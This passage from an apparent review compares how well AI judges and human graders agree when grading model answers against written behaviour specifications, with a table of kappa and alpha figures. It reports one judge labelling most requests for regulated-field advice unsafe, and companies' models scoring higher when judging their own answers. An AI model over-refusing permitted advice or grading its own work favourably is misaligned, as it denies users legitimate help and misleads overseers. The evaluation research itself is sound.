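Most tests of compliance with written rules use two labels, sometimes made by merging the points on a longer scale. The table shows kappa, except for Vishnubhotla and colleagues, who report alpha. Their figures measure agreement on whether English responses were safe. The table lists decisions and regulated advice first, then violence and similar harms.

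| Study | Grades | People with each other | Judges with people | Judges with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | yes/no | 0.76 | 0.71 | – |
| Reese and colleagues | yes/no, seven criteria | 0.80 | 0.56 to 0.75 | – |
| *Reasoning over Boundaries* | yes/no for each rule | – | 0.86 | – |
| Ahmed and colleagues | true/false | −0.02 to 0.23 | −0.09 to 0.34 | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | three labels, merged into two | – | – | 0.42 |
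| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | yes/no, six criteria | – | – | −0.04 and 0.60 |
| Guo and Wolfe | 1–7, merged into two | – | – | – |

Agreement varies very widely within this single format, so having only two grades doesn't guarantee high agreement. Most of the high figures come from narrow questions about one stated behaviour. Zhang and colleagues gave each judge OpenAI's entire specification and asked whether an answer complied with it, which left the judge to decide which rules applied.

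Their three judges could answer "compliant", "non-compliant" or "ambiguous", and the researchers counted the last two as problematic. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 48.1% of 5,000 answers and o3 flagged 35.5%. The two agreed on 67.5%. If that agreement refers to the merged labels, as the reported kappa suggests, Claude alone flagged about 22.5% of the answers and o3 alone flagged about 10%. Making Claude more lenient could make the totals equal, but the two would still disagree about many answers. The researchers checked examples and found that most disagreements came from different readings of the rules.

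Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a similar cause for their alpha of −0.04. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the responses to the first kind of request unsafe because it treated such advice in regulated fields as something a language model shouldn't give. The judges also differed in how often they used a middle category when they labelled the requests, rather than the responses, as safe, dual-use or unsafe. Haiku labelled 14% of the first kind of request dual-use, while Gemma labelled 59% of them dual-use.

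More precise definitions can reduce such differences. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) gave AI judges a detailed document for each category of content, which reduced disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57 on ordinary conversations. People followed the same documents less closely and often relied on intuition. Detailed definitions may therefore improve agreement among AI judges more than their agreement with people, as in Han and Kim's experiment.

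Some human checks also make a judge look better than it is. In one test, *SpecAlign* (2026) showed people the judge's scores for each rule and asked whether they agreed. People may accept a reasonable-looking score they wouldn't have chosen themselves, so the result isn't comparable with agreement between independent graders.

OpenAI's published test has no figure for agreement with people. Guo and Wolfe checked the short rubric for each prompt against made-up answers that people had labelled compliant or non-compliant, and reviewed any mismatches, but they don't report how many there were. *SpecEval*, an outside study, estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, complied in 84% of tests based on Anthropic's 2023 constitution. The choice of judge could change a model's score by more than 9 points, more than the gap between Anthropic's 82% and OpenAI's 76% when each company's model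 judged its own answers.

None of the studies in the table asked the same judges to grade the same answers with both a pass/fail prompt and a longer scale. Reese and colleagues changed the criteria along with the scale, and Guo and Wolfe don't say how a yes/no prompt would have performed. *Unpredictable Safety* reports agreement on both verdicts and grades for the same responses, but doesn't test whether asking for grades changed the verdicts.
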